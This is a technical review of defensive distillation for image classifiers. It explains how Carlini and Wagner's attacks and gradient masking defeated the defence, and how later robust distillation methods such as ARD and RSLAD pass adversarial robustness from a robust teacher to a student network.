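The MNIST figure is just below the limit of 112 pixels. Since nearly every attempt failed at that temperature, the figure probably reflects the attack's stopping point more than the distance to the nearest misclassified image. The paper defines robustness in terms of the smallest change that any attacker could find, but these results show only that one attack needed larger changes.

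The confidence measurements fit the argument badly, because soft targets were supposed to prevent overconfidence and yet measured confidence rose with the distillation temperature. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Papernot and colleagues recorded the network's probability for its predicted class if the prediction was right and zero if it was wrong, then averaged the results. The average was 71.85% after distillation at T = 1, 78.05% at T = 5 and 81.06% at T = 20. Since the T = 20 student classified 81.39% of the images correctly, it must have given its correct answers an average probability of more than 99%. Papernot and colleagues counted the higher confidence as an advantage.

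It also undermines their explanation of why the benefit levels off at high temperatures. They suggested that the soft targets are by then nearly uniform, so raising the temperature further changes little. They reported that the CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the 0.10 of an even split between ten classes. But a student that matched the T = 20 targets would have an average highest probability of around 0.72 at T = 1. The actual student was far more confident, so its logits must have been much further apart than these figures imply.

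### The label-smoothing control

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether softened labels would work without a teacher. They trained the MNIST network on targets of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for every other class, nearly the same as label smoothing with α = 0.1. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against this network, compared with less than 1% against the distilled one. They attributed the difference to the information about similar classes in a teacher's probabilities, which smoothed labels lack.

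The control rules out the explanation that any softening of the labels would stop this attack, but it doesn't support the paper's preferred explanation, class similarity. The paper doesn't mention raising the temperature for the label-smoothed network, so that network probably differed from the distilled one in temperature as well as in what its labels contained about similar classes. The student distilled at T = 1 helps to separate these two factors. It learned from a teacher's probabilities, including whatever they contained about similar classes, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time, slightly more often than against label smoothing. A fair test of class similarity would have used evenly smoothed labels at T = 100.

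Warde-Farley and Goodfellow had independently found that label smoothing partly protects against the one-step fast gradient sign method. To reconcile this with conflicting results, Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing may be enough against an attack that takes little computation but not against one that recomputes its gradients after every step.

Papernot and colleagues didn't compare the defence with standard regularisation methods such as weight decay, arguing that adversarial examples are not an ordinary overfitting problem. That argument seems to conflict with the premise that soft targets help by stopping the network from fitting its training images too tightly.

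### An attacker who knows about the defence

The 2015 tests used a single attack and a single measure of distance. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still succeed, including the fast gradient sign method and the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, though they expected distillation to help against these too. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Changing each pixel by up to 0.3, the attack fooled the undefended network 88.03% of the time and the student distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

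This extended the evidence to changes spread over the whole image, but not to a different kind of attack, because the one-step method and the pixel-pair method both follow the input gradient of the network under attack. If distillation had only made that gradient too small to use, both methods would fail, however close the nearest misclassified image was.

Neither test involved an attacker who had adapted to the defence. In their 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues argued that adapting would not help much. They claimed that defensive distillation doesn't start an arms race, because the existing attacks are designed to be approximately optimal whatever network they target. Even if an attacker knew about the defence, they wrote, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

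The attack they used gives little support to the claim of near-optimality. They had earlier described it as a heuristic search that never reverses a choice, so a poor early choice of pixels stays in the image. In July 2016, the same month as the follow-up test, Carlini and Wagner published a modified version of the attack that broke the defence. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the defence.

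## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation stopped the attacks of its time by making a network's gradients vanish. The images that fool the network were still about as close to the original images as before, and better attacks soon found them.

### Logits that grow with the temperature

The teacher trains on hard labels at temperature T, so it lowers its loss by giving the correct class a probability near 1. This requires its logits, after division by T, to be about as far apart as an ordinary network's. At T = 100, the teacher therefore learns logits about 100 times larger. The student learns large logits too, because it matches the teacher's soft targets at the same temperature. When the developer then sets T back to 1, the student's logits are no longer divided by 100, so they stay large.

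Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST in July 2016 and added up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as much.

Suppose that in an ordinary network the logit of the correct class is 5 higher than the next-highest logit. In the distilled network the gap is then about 500, and at T = 1 the second class has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of that probability is proportional to the probability itself, so it is also zero, and an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixels. Dividing the logits by 100 brings the gap back to 5. The second class then has a probability of $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, and the gradient is usable again.

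A softmax is saturated when it gives one class almost all the probability. Saturation also accounts for the extremely small gradients and the student's high confidence, both measured in 2015, which the original argument left unexplained.

### The same errors at the same distance

The temperature never changes which class a network ranks first, whether the image is altered or ordinary. A network therefore makes the same mistakes when run at T = 1 as at T = 100, and the nearest adversarial example to any photograph is the same image at both temperatures. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives the general rule that rescaling a classifier's logits, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change its adversarial examples.

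In a simplified example with two classes, an attacker moves an image step by step towards the rival class. The ordinary network's lead starts at 5 and falls by 0.5 for every 0.01 of distance. The distilled network has learned the same function multiplied by 100. The gradients are of the rival class's probability at T = 1, as 32-bit arithmetic would store them.

| Distance moved | Lead, ordinary | Gradient, ordinary | Lead, distilled | Gradient, distilled |
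|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.33 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 50 | $10^{-18}$ |
| 0.10 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 1,250 |

Both networks' predictions change at a distance of 0.10. The ordinary network's probabilities change steadily from the start, while the distilled network's stay flat for almost the whole distance and then jump.

This refutes the premise that a network with smaller input gradients is harder to fool. It also undermines the belief that the student keeps the low sensitivity it learned at high temperature. In the example, the distilled network's logits are 100 times as sensitive to each pixel as the ordinary network's, and only the saturated softmax hides this sensitivity.

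A real distilled network is not an exact multiple of an ordinary one, because it trained on different targets and ended up with different weights. The scaling argument therefore doesn't rule out that distillation moved the decision boundaries further from the images. Testing this required an attack that still works when the logits are large.

### Three changes to the old attack

Carlini and Wagner started from the pixel-pair attack that the defence had stopped. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took gradients from the resulting probabilities. They also scored each candidate by the difference between its effects on the target class and on the other classes, instead of by their product as in the original attack. Finally, they searched over single pixels instead of pairs, which required several hundred times less computation without reducing accuracy.

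At T = 100, the modified attack made the network misclassify 96.4% of digits as the chosen wrong class, altering 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack almost always failed at that temperature. According to Carlini and Wagner, the modified attack also worked at every other temperature they tried between 1 and 100.

Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. By these figures the distilled network was easier to attack, but Carlini and Wagner said the comparison was not entirely fair because they had made their changes to the attack with distilled networks in mind. The comparison supports the claim that distillation had not made the network safer, but it is weak evidence that distillation had made it less safe.

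They also worked out why the attack's original version, which takes its gradients directly from the logits, fails on a distilled network. It fails because it counts all logits equally, not because the gradients vanish. A class with a logit of −100 has no chance of winning and would still have none at −90, but the attack counts that change anyway. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects that pixel. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes about 100 times larger, along with the relevant ones.

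Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. In this case, the attacker needed to know little more than the temperature.

### An attack aimed at the logits

The second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dispenses even with the temperature. Carlini and Wagner returned to the way Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem, as a search for a small change *r* that puts an image *x* in a chosen class *t*, and replaced the loss. For Euclidean distance, their attack minimises

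$$\lVert r \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+r), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i*, and *c* sets how much weight the attack puts on reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small. With κ = 0, *f* measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit reaches that level. For logits of 10, 6 and 0 with "garbage truck" as the target, *f* is 4. In a distilled network with logits of 1,000, 600 and 0, *f* is 400, which is just as easy to reduce by gradient descent with a smaller *c*. The attack finds a suitable *c* by trying a range of values and narrowing it down.

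The choice of *f* mattered even without distillation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on ordinary networks. In one set of trials, using the difference between logits always produced an adversarial example, while using the same difference between softmax probabilities did so only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded, but it changed the input about 25% more than the logit difference did.

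They built a version of the attack for each of the three distance measures and ran all three against ordinary networks and networks distilled at T = 100. Every attempt succeeded on both, even when the target was the hardest class to reach. The table compares the average change needed for a randomly chosen target class.

| Data and measure | Ordinary | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed ($L_0$) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
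| MNIST, Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, largest change ($L_\infty$) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed ($L_0$) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance ($L_2$) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change ($L_\infty$) | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That conclusion fits the digits better than the colour photographs, where two of the three distances rose by more than three quarters. But those distances were very small to begin with. The largest change rose from about three steps to about six (0.023) on the 256-step scale of an image file, so a distilled CIFAR-10 network still fails on images that have barely changed.

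Their most telling experiment varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The old attack's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. With the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had disabled the old attack without removing the nearby inputs that the network misclassified.

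### Examples made on another network

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer. Carlini and Wagner made the examples transfer better by using κ to push them well past the ordinary network's decision boundary. At κ = 20, the attack continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by 20.

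They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, then made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. Between two ordinary networks, transfer rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the examples also transferred, but success reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network was somewhat harder to fool, but an attacker could overcome this by raising κ.

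This method assumes that the attacker has training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that assumption, and the two lead inventors of defensive distillation were among them. Their attacker can only submit images and see which class the target picks. The attack trains a substitute network as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and have the target label them.
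2. Train a substitute on these labels.
3. Use the substitute's gradients to move each image a small step in a direction in which its output changes quickly, and add the moved copies to the set.
4. Have the target label the new images, retrain the substitute and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Make adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the target.

The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. With 800 queries, the attack made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%.

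Neither service offered defensive distillation, so the team trained its own distilled MNIST targets at T = 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every temperature when it used the substitute's. The substitute is also a student of the distilled network, but it learns from hard labels at an ordinary temperature, so it picks up roughly the same decision boundaries without the oversized logits.

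Some attacks need no gradients from any network. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) used one that moves a misclassified image towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the target network still misclassifies it. The attack uses only the predicted class, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it also broke defensive distillation. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported 100% success with another white-box attack and considerable success with black-box ones.

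### Gradient masking and its signs

Papernot, Jha and colleagues called the general problem gradient masking. A defence masks gradients if it leaves an attacker without useful gradients but the attacker can still find inputs that the model gets wrong. Defensive distillation does this by accident. Other defences do it by using components that have no gradient or by adding randomness.

Real robustness and masked gradients can look identical in a single test, because the attack fails in both cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five results that should make a researcher suspicious:

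- One-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples near an image when gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

None of the results on this list could occur if the attack worked properly. An attacker who sees the weights can ignore them, so seeing them can't make a working attack less successful. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so if that attacker fails, the attack is at fault. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not catch every case.

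Defensive distillation shows at least two of the signs. The fast gradient sign method worked better when attackers computed the adversarial images on a substitute network than when they computed them on the distilled network itself. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, all the earlier attacks failed on distilled networks, even though the tests counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image.

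The problem was still common two years later. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to zero.

### The inventors' replies

Vanishing gradients also seemed to explain why the fast gradient sign method had failed in Papernot and McDaniel's test of July 2016. But the method still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, which should have restored the gradients. They wrote that they could not say why, and nobody in this exchange resolved the question. The defence still fails, since the same method succeeds through a substitute model, but the scaling of the logits does not fully explain what distillation does to a network.

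In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that completely effective defences against adversarial examples did not yet exist. A few months later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that both substitute models and optimisation attacks could evade their defence, and proposed a replacement.

The new version keeps the two-stage training and little else. Both networks now train at T = 1, so the logits have no reason to grow. The student has one extra class, for outliers, and its labels no longer contain the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes. They contain a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. To obtain it, the developer runs each training image through the teacher about 20 times with dropout still on and computes how much the logits vary. If σ is that variation and $\sigma_{\max}$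 the largest value for any training image, the label is

$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

and zero for every other class. With α = 0.9, the value used in the tests, an image with half the maximum variation gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class has the larger share, and the student learns to reject the image. The hope is that the student will also reject altered images, because they lie far from anything it has seen. Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one, which is closely related to the quantity that Carlini and Wagner's attack works on.

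So the replacement drops both the high temperature and the information about similar classes, the two things the 2015 paper credited for the protection.

They tested it only on MNIST. The new student classified 97.28% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of them as outliers. Three attacks had fooled the undefended network between 90.8% and 96.0% of the time. Against the fast gradient method and the pixel-pair attack, the student rejected or correctly classified a large share of altered digits up to a Euclidean distance of about 4. An optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's could still fool it for a certain range of confidence settings.

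Adversarial examples made on other networks, both defended and undefended, did about as well as attacks on the student itself. That is a good sign, because masked gradients usually make white-box attacks less effective than transferred examples. Papernot and McDaniel nonetheless called the evaluation preliminary, offered no formal guarantee, and noted that the benefit fades as the changes to the image get larger. They ran the two slower attacks on fewer images, which makes those results less certain. The attacks were existing methods, adapted only to target the ordinary classes and avoid the outlier class, and the paper describes none designed around the new labels. Independent tests of this version are hard to find, so its robustness remains largely unproven.

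### Attacks designed for the defence

The episode changed what researchers accept as evidence that a defence works. A failed attack proves little by itself, because a better one may succeed. As Athalye and colleagues put it, the defender has to show that there is no way past the defence, because an attacker needs to find only one.

In their first paper, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to find out why existing attacks fail on it and whether small changes would make them work. In a later talk, they said more bluntly, "Robustness against weak attacks is useless." An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues described adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for testing defences, but found that researchers often apply the standard badly. They broke thirteen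 defences published at leading conferences, whose inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Oversized logits also appeared in later networks trained without distillation. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used projected gradient descent to attack a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper. This standard attack takes many small gradient steps and stays within a set distance of the original image. Almost every entry in the gradient was zero, and the attack had little success. When they divided the logits by a constant, the attack found far more adversarial examples.

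Their remedy is a loss that doesn't depend on scale at all:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Croce and Hein's loss divides the correct class's lead over the best other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, then negates the result. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 6 and 0, the loss is −4/10, or −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4. The same change would increase the size of Carlini and Wagner's loss from 4 to 400, and Croce and Hein point out that a developer could in principle defeat that loss with an extreme enough scale.

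Croce and Hein combined an attack using this loss with three others, one of which uses no gradients, to create AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace an attack tailored to the defence. The two positions are compatible, because AutoAttack can rule out weak defences before anyone designs a tailored attack.

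*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defence that gives some training examples more weight than others. It found that the weighting had caused gradient masking that was hard to detect without an attack that rescales the logits.

### Recent claims that it works

Some recent papers still present defensive distillation as effective. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the success rates from 2015 without running its own tests. It attributes the "remarkable improvement" to smaller gradients, which are actually a symptom of the defense's flaw.

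*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports a new measurement, in which defensive distillation reduced the success of attacks by 38%, compared with 58% for adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. The paper claims only moderate robustness against "less aggressive attacks", which suggests that the attacks were not adapted to the defence. If they took their gradients through a saturated softmax, one would expect a reduction of this kind even if the network had become no harder to fool. Repeating the attacks with the logits divided by T would be an easy way to check.

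*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) acknowledges that adaptive attacks defeat defensive distillation but describes it as feasible against black-box noise and universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on many images. But random noise is a weak attack on any network, and the 2016 experiments showed no protection at any temperature against a black-box attacker who trains a substitute model.

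Other recent work is more sceptical. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that defensive distillation needs support from adversarial training or a system that detects altered inputs. It also warns that the method is still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. This understates the problem, since Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attacks succeeded every time. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) no longer considers defensive distillation a reliable defence by itself, but credits it with showing the importance of smooth decision boundaries. The experiments offer little support for this, because raising the temperature didn't change the distance to the boundary.

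## Passing on robustness from a robust teacher

Defensive distillation used an ordinary teacher, and the distillation itself was meant to make the student hard to fool. Later methods start with a teacher that already resists attacks and use distillation to pass that resistance to a smaller student. The goal is high robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit.

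An ordinary teacher has no robustness to pass on. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an ordinary ResNet18 at T = 30 on CIFAR-10. The teacher and its students each classified at least 93% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the teacher its robustness. It trains a network on the worst altered version of each image that an attack can find:

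$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. The inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the change that raises the loss most. Developers usually run projected gradient descent for about ten steps. Each step moves every colour value by 2/255, and no value can end up more than 8/255 from the original, which is eight levels on the 256-level scale of an image file. The outer update adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The search must be repeated for every batch, because each update changes which alterations fool the network.

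Adversarial training is slow. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to train a MobileNetV2 this way, compared with 5 hours to distil one on clean images.

Small networks also gain less from adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained three sizes of network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on the clean and altered image. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 53.08% for WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the usual width), 49.23% for ResNet-18 and 47.17% for MobileNetV2. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the whole regions around the training images, not just the images themselves.

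In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 small networks (MobileNetV2) and 60 larger ones (WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, using six methods with ten random starts each. All 60 small networks failed to learn the same 8,979 images, but the 60 larger ones had only 1,559 failures in common. A larger network can therefore learn most of the images that a small one cannot.

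### Distilling on clean images only

If a student could learn robustness from a teacher's outputs on clean images, only the teacher would need the compute-intensive training. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack is projected gradient descent with 20 steps.

| Teacher | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
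|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.61 | 85.60 | 21.69 |

The first student kept 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy without training on any attacked images. Temperature made little difference. Robust accuracy was 35.4% at T = 1 and stayed between 38.2% and 38.7% from T = 10 to T = 100. The protection therefore did not come from a high temperature, although it had seemed to in defensive distillation.

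The WideResNets passed on much less robustness, although they were more robust themselves. The second student's clean accuracy was 8 points higher than its teacher's, so it had evidently learned an ordinary, accurate classifier instead of copying the teacher. The large teacher had probably fitted its training images so closely that its probabilities for them were almost hard labels. Hard labels had the same effect in distillation from the ResNet18, where giving them a weight of just 5% raised the student's clean accuracy to 91.58% and cut its robust accuracy to 9.65%. Little robustness transferred on CIFAR-100 either, where a WideResNet with a robust accuracy of 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%.

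### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Goldblum and colleagues therefore put the attack back into the student's training. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), works as follows:

1. Train a large teacher adversarially.
2. Compute the teacher's probabilities for the clean training images.
3. For each batch, attack the student as it currently stands, looking for the changes that most increase its cross-entropy with the correct labels.
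4. Run the altered images through the student and compare its probabilities with the teacher's for the clean originals.
5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference, then attack the next batch.

With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $x'$ for the altered image, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(T)}(x)\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,D\big(p^{(T)}(x),\,q^{(T)}(x')\big)$$

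where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The important difference from the ordinary distillation loss is that the student sees $x'$ while the teacher sees $x$. The team usually set α to 1, which removes the hard labels from the loss.

Suppose the teacher gives a clean photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog, and the student gives the altered version 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. At T = 1, the gradient on the student's cat logit is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. Adversarial training with a hard label would make it 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, and would keep raising the student's cat probability towards 1, even though the image was altered to look less like a cat.

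The team also tried using the teacher's outputs on the altered images as targets, but both clean and robust accuracy fell. Using clean images also lets a developer store the teacher's outputs instead of running a large network throughout training.

With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, a MobileNetV2 student reached a robust accuracy of 50.42%, up from 21.69% with clean distillation. The same network reached 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher. The student had about 5% of its teacher's parameters and needed 1.4% of the computation per image.

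A control in the paper's appendix shows how much of the student's robustness comes from the teacher. A MobileNetV2 student trained with ARD reached 44.61% robust accuracy with an ordinary ResNet18 teacher, which has no robustness at all, and 50.22% with an adversarially trained ResNet18. Most of the student's robustness thus comes from its own training on attacked images, and a robust teacher adds 3 to 6 points, depending on the comparison.

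Some students were more robust than their teachers. A ResNet18 teacher had 44.46% robust accuracy, and the ResNet18 student distilled from it reached 51.21%. That gain is probably inflated, because Zi and colleagues got 49.11% against a similar attack using ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture.

### Soft targets in every part of the loss

ARD still uses hard labels to direct the attack on the student. Zi and colleagues replaced these too. They noticed that TRADES is already a kind of self-distillation, since it trains a network's output on an altered image to match its own output on the clean one. ARD puts a stronger network in the teacher's place. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), uses the robust teacher's probabilities in all three places where a label could appear:

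$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(p(x),\,q(x)\big) + \alpha\,D\big(p(x),\,q(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\,q(x')\big)$$

The attack now searches for the altered image on which the student differs most from the teacher. The temperature stays at 1 because the team found that raising it was no longer necessary.

For a ResNet-18 student, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from ARD's 49.19% to 51.49%. RSLAD also trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, and ARD with 300 passes reached 49.70%, so the new loss accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.3 points. Changing only the attack gave 50.35% and changing only the student's training loss gave 49.94%, so the two changes work better together than alone.

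### When the teacher gets altered images wrong

An adversarially trained teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but the student trains on images altered to fool the student. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that the teacher becomes less accurate on these images as training goes on. The teacher doesn't change, but the images get harder as the student becomes more robust.

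They divided the images into three groups. If the teacher classifies both the clean and the altered image correctly, the student should follow the teacher. If the teacher is right only about the clean image, the student should also use its own output on the clean image as a target. If the teacher is wrong about both, the student should use only its own output. The version of their method built on ARD approximates this with

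$$D\big(p(x),\,q(x')\big) + \gamma\,D\big(q(x),\,q(x')\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 - p_y(x')^{0.1}$$

where $p_y(x')$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class on the altered image. When that probability is 0.5, γ is 0.07. When it is 0.01, γ is still only 0.37, and the teacher's term keeps its full weight, so the student never stops imitating a teacher that is wrong. On CIFAR-10, γ stays at zero for the first 60 passes, while the student's own outputs are too poor to use.

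The gains were small. With ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from ARD's 48.05% to 48.66% with one teacher and from 49.92% to 50.17% with another.

### Results under AutoAttack

Zi and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, each with a ResNet-18 student. The three distillation methods used the WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES as the teacher. The attack is AutoAttack with a maximum change of 8/255 per colour value, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

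| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.65 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 83.38 | 45.83 |
| TRADES | 81.93 | 49.23 |
| ARD | 83.93 | 49.19 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 83.24 | 49.10 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 |
| *Teacher* | *84.92* | *53.08* |

ARD and the method from Zhu and colleagues were no more robust than TRADES, which needs no teacher, though they classified more clean images correctly. A network trained with RSLAD was 2.3 points more robust than one trained with TRADES and came within 1.6 points of its teacher, which was about four times as large. Every method in the table lost around 10 points of accuracy on clean images.

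Goldblum and colleagues tested ARD before AutoAttack existed. They used attacks of up to 1,000 steps, which lowered the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy only from 50.42% to 49.98%. AutoAttack is harder to resist, and the ResNet-18 trained with ARD scored 49.19% against it, compared with 54.20% against one 20-step attack. The early figures were therefore several points too high, but the ResNet-18 kept most of its measured robustness.

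The usual signs of gradient masking are absent. A black-box attack that uses no gradients left the RSLAD student with 57.90% accuracy, and examples transferred from another network left it with about 64%. Both attacks were weaker than the white-box ones, as expected when a network's gradients are usable. There is also less reason to expect masking here than in defensive distillation. ARD's teacher trains at T = 1, so a student that matches it has logits of ordinary size, even if both networks use T = 30 during distillation. However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and an attack tailored to these students might reduce their accuracy further.

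### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks overfit. Their accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tried several standard remedies, including penalties on large weights and altered training images, and found none that reliably beat stopping training at the peak.

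Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, distilled from two teachers, one robust and one ordinary, and averaged the student's weights over the course of training. On several data sets, this raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points but robust accuracy by only 0.22 to 2.03 points. They regarded the weight averaging as essential, but *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that distillation from a robust teacher prevents robust overfitting by itself if the developer tunes its settings well.

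Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with RSLAD on three kinds of soft target and found that the kind affects robustness. The table gives each student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best point in training and at the end, with standard adversarial training for comparison.

| Targets | Best | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (adversarial training) | 45.83 | 43.64 | −2.19 |
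| Smoothed labels, no teacher | 47.88 | 43.92 | −3.96 |
| Ordinary teacher's probabilities | 42.87 | 42.08 | −0.79 |
| Robust teacher's probabilities | 51.49 | 51.32 | −0.17 |

Evenly smoothed labels helped at first but did not stop the overfitting. An ordinary teacher's probabilities were worse than hard labels, probably because they reflect image patterns that an attacker can easily disturb. Only the robust teacher's probabilities gave high accuracy that lasted.

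These figures also show roughly how much of RSLAD's benefit comes from less overfitting. Its lead over standard adversarial training was 7.7 points at the end of training and 5.7 points when each method was at its best. About 2 points therefore come from avoiding the late decline, and a developer could get those without a teacher by stopping early. TRADES, which also uses no teacher, gets 3.4 of the remaining 5.7 points.

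A related explanation is that hard labels make a network overconfident, because they assign full probability to one class even when an attack has altered the image as far as the limit allows. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to such labels and find that robust networks tend to give smoother probabilities that better match how often they are right.

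### Choosing a teacher

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues distilled six teachers into a ResNet-18 and found that the student's robustness rose with the teacher's size up to WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They called this robust saturation and attributed it to the gap in capacity between teacher and student. But size was not the only difference, because another research group had trained the two largest teachers differently.

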